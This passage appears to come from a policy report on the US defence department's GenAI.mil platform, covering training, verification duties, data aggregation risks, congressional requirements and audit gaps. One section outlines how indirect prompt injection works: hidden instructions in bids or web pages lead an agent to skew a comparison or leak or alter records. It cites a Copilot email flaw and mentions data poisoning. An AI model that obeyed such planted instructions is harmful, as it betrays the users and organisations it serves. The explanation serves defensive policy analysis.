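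The Army holds staff responsible for what they do with the AI's output, not for the output itself. If an analyst asks GenAI.mil how many trucks a contract covers and gets the wrong number, she is not at fault for the wrong answer, but she becomes responsible when she puts it in a briefing. This is sensible because she knows what the briefing is for, and it stops staff from blaming the AI. But she may not know which questions the model tends to get wrong, and the department has not published an error rate she could check.

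These duties are normal for government. Under USAi's *Rules of behavior*, which cover the civilian agencies' shared AI platform, users are also responsible for verifying facts and should expect monitoring. A Pentagon spokesperson, describing earlier guidance, told DefenseScoop that the department's offices should document the risks of each use and decide which to accept, rather than ban the tools outright.

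### How many users have had training?

The department has offered free training since GenAI.mil opened. In May Stanley told Congress that the platform had trained more than 30,000 people, or about 2.5% of the 1.2 million users he cited in the same testimony. In June Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was still a waiting list. Those sign-ups equaled about 3% of the 1.5 million users he cited.

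The waiting list was probably for live classes, since recorded ones don't need one. Both figures may leave out people who used the platform's self-help material or took a course run by their own service, so the share with some training is likely higher. By the end of August, staff could take live or on-demand training for each of the three products, according to Lopez.

Staff want more training. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a GenAI.mil workshop at an Oklahoma air base where even the smaller breakout sessions filled past capacity. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April on a four-day Marine Corps workshop where many attendees said they lacked instruction on how to get and use AI tools. Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said training had come up "many times as the most important thing we need to do".

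In July, Clark told a MeriTalk event that some Marines "just jump in and use it" while others are very hesitant. In his view, wider adoption depends less on the technology than on training, leaders who take an interest, and showing people how the tool helps with their daily work. Michael, by contrast, had said that staff already knew from their private lives what AI could do. Both can be right, because someone who plans holidays with ChatGPT will have no trouble logging in to the tool at work but may not know whether to trust it with a maintenance schedule.

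The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* requires every active-duty and reserve Marine, roughly 200,000 people, to finish a basic AI course by 31 December 2026. The course takes about 45 minutes, and Marines take it only once, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*. By contrast, the U.S. Army (2025) requires its personnel to repeat information security and records management training every year, although AI products change much faster than records management rules.

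In November the department made AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). For everyone else, the department was still creating some "very basic" but required AI training, said Rebecca Morgan, who directs the academy of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). That was on 7 December, almost exactly a year after Hegseth told every employee to start using the platform.

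A short general course can warn people that models invent things. But to learn which clauses a model tends to misquote, a contracting officer needs practice on her own kind of work, with someone to point out the errors. Congress has ordered something close to this in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff of any skill level can experiment without affecting real operations.

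### Overreliance on fluent answers

A language model writes as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, which misleads readers who take good prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. An employee who has checked ten answers and found no errors will probably check the eleventh less carefully, and she may paste an invented figure from it into a memo. Her commander, seeing the figure in an official memo, has even less reason to doubt it. If a colleague later uploads the memo as a source, GenAI.mil may repeat the figure and cite the memo.

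In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer. Semper Admin Portal lists the same mistake, treating AI output as authoritative, among Marines' common errors, though it gives no figures. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the systems can be quite unreliable and that "there's a risk of overconfidence in them".

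The safeguard is the duty to verify, which Semper Admin Portal applies to every fact, citation and figure. Checking all of these would catch most invented facts, but it uses up much of the time the tool saves, and many people will skip it when busy. A rule that required full checks for contracts, orders and reports to Congress, and lighter checks for routine email, would be more likely to work. Labels also help, because commanders can see which memos to read with more suspicion.

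### Hidden instructions in a document

Security researchers call this problem indirect prompt injection. In outline, it works like this:

1. An outsider writes a document or web page that contains instructions meant for an AI tool, perhaps where a human reader won't notice them.
2. An employee gives the document to an agent with an ordinary request, such as comparing several companies' bids.
3. The model receives the request and the document together as text. It has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions came from the employee.
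4. If it follows the outsider's instructions, the damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only writes may produce a comparison that favours one bidder. An agent that can send email or change records could give away information or alter it.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could have made the assistant leak internal data, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

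GenAI.mil's users regularly give it text from outsiders, including bids and web pages. Yet the Marine Corps' 2024 guidance, its January order and the Semper Admin Portal page don't warn that such text can contain hidden instructions to the AI. They tell Marines not to enter certain information and to check the output. Checking catches false statements more easily than omissions. For example, a bid summary that leaves out one company's late deliveries still looks normal.

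Better protection comes from the agent's design, which should give it access only to the data its task needs and require a person to approve anything it sends or changes. Many GenAI.mil agents are safe from the worst outcome because they can't act in other programs, the same limit that frustrated the official who wanted help with email. That limit may not last, since Clark said in July that the department would soon expand the access that lets users with scripting skills build more advanced automations.

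In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress also required a security framework for the department's AI systems that covers adversarial tampering and "data poisoning", the corruption of the data that a model learns from. Two National Defense University researchers, Annett and Giordano, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that adversaries could disrupt military operations without firing a shot, by corrupting data or manipulating models.

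### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

Olness warns about "classification by aggregation", in which unclassified pieces of information become classified when combined. Suppose a clerk uploads a crew's leave dates, a fuel order and a harbour schedule to GenAI.mil, which she is allowed to do because all three files are unclassified. She asks for a single table sorted by date, and the table shows when a particular warship will sail, which the Navy may treat as secret. If it does, she now has a secret document, without a secret marking, on a network that cannot lawfully hold it, and the platform has saved it in her chat history.

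Cleaning up afterwards is difficult. "Once it's in, it's part of the system", Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The best-known military case involved the fitness app Strava, not generative AI. In January 2018, people noticed that Strava's public map of exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, because it combined thousands of soldiers' jogs that individually revealed little. That August, the department banned location-tracking features on devices in operational areas.

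The written rules are weakest here because they sort data by type before it goes in, while the danger appears only in what comes out. Semper Admin Portal's advice to enter no more personal data than the task needs reduces the risk, especially now that the platform accepts home addresses and information about children. The Army's yearly security training should also help people recognise a sensitive combination. For the clerk's table, though, the useful check would be having a security officer review it before she shares it, or using software that scans the output as well as the input.

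### Is AI like a web browser?

When someone at the Hudson Institute raised the risks of AI in June, Michael said the department already handles a similar risk with web browsers. "The same rules apply to your web browser", he said. Staff could use a browser to search for things they shouldn't, but policies prohibit that, and he said AI is "not that different".

The comparison is fair for deliberate misuse, since an employee can look for forbidden material with either tool and faces the same discipline. It also fits careless disclosure reasonably well, because people could paste sensitive text into websites long before chatbots existed.

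Comparing GenAI.mil to a browser doesn't work for accuracy, because a browser displays a page that somebody else wrote, usually with a visible source, while GenAI.mil writes a new answer each time. Stanley told Congress that some agents provide "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" and are replacing "static manuals". An officer who asks an agent instead of opening the manual reads a paraphrase of the approved text, and the paraphrase might omit the exception that protects a hospital. The officer could then break the law of war while following every rule about acceptable use.

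Agents that can act are even less like an ordinary browser, because a browser waits for a click and an agent may take twenty steps after one instruction. Users have a duty to verify output before using it, but they have no chance to check an email that an agent sends itself. An agent is more like a new employee. The department limits what a new employee may sign, has a supervisor review the work, and keeps records of who did what.

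At the time, most agents on GenAI.mil only produced text. Michael said more advanced uses would grow as the department got "the right policies in place". In June, his comparison was a reasonable answer about drafting job descriptions, but it would be a poor basis for those later policies.

### What Congress requires

Congress sets most of its rules for the department's AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on military policy. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. One provision, which clearly covers GenAI.mil, requires the department to assess every "major" AI system, meaning one that at least 500 of its people use in a year. The department must write a standard assessment method by 1 June 2027 and complete the assessments by 1 January 2028.

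By then GenAI.mil will be more than two years old. If the department keeps to Hegseth's 30-day target, the platform will be running models in January 2028 that do not exist yet, and staff will have stopped using the ones they rely on today. Basumallik and colleagues make the same complaint about the timetable. They also note that Congress set no minimum performance standard, which they find partly understandable because a standard fixed in law could soon be out of date.

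A bigger weakness is that the head of the CDAO leads the team that must write the method, so the office will judge its own work, as with the usage metrics. Congress has some protection against this because the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone. Lawmakers could use those briefings to ask for error rates.

A bipartisan Senate bill would order the secretary to create new reporting requirements for the commercial frontier models the department uses and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

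Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The committee versions included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department. This would be useful because a unit that discovered a hidden instruction in a bid could warn the others.

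The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for software that automatically manages data security in AI systems. Such tools typically find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can reach it, which could help with the problem of combined facts. The House Armed Services Committee released the bill's final text on 8 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, and Congress had yet to vote on it.

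### Auditors, testers and the missing inventory

GAO, Congress's auditor, published its main review of generative AI at federal agencies in July 2025, five months before GenAI.mil opened. It had earlier found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and the Pentagon agreed to write some, FEDweek reported.

The DoW Office of Inspector General announced on 29 June, in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), that it would check which of its past recommendations on AI remained open. One of the earlier reports, from November 2024, examined how well the CDAO governs and buys AI. The evaluators will work partly in Michael's office, so they may well look at rules that apply to GenAI.mil, but the announcement does not name the platform.

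In May the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) also published an audit of whether controls in Advana, the department's older data system, kept incoming data reliable. This matters for GenAI.mil because the CDAO is turning Advana into the War Data Platform, which Olness describes as a source for GenAI.mil's answers. Errors in that data can lead to wrong answers even when the model works correctly.

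The department's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether systems work in realistic conditions. It does not appear to have published a test of GenAI.mil either. Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half, so it may have little capacity to test a website in addition to missiles and aircraft. The final fiscal 2027 bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

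Outsiders also lack a basic list of the department's AI uses. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made this a legal requirement and told agencies to publish the inventories. According to GAO, the department is exempt from the statutory and public reporting requirements. Secrecy justifies part of the exemption, since the department can't reasonably be expected to publish how it finds targets. It is a weaker reason to withhold a list of office uses, because the 2020 order covered only unclassified and nonsensitive uses.

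Compiling a list is not much of an obstacle, at least for the Navy. According to ExecutiveGov, its leaders ordered every command on 28 January to report all current and planned generative AI tools within 15 days, for a combined report to the secretary of the Navy. If the commands complied, the Navy already has much of the information for a public inventory and would mainly need to remove the sensitive entries.
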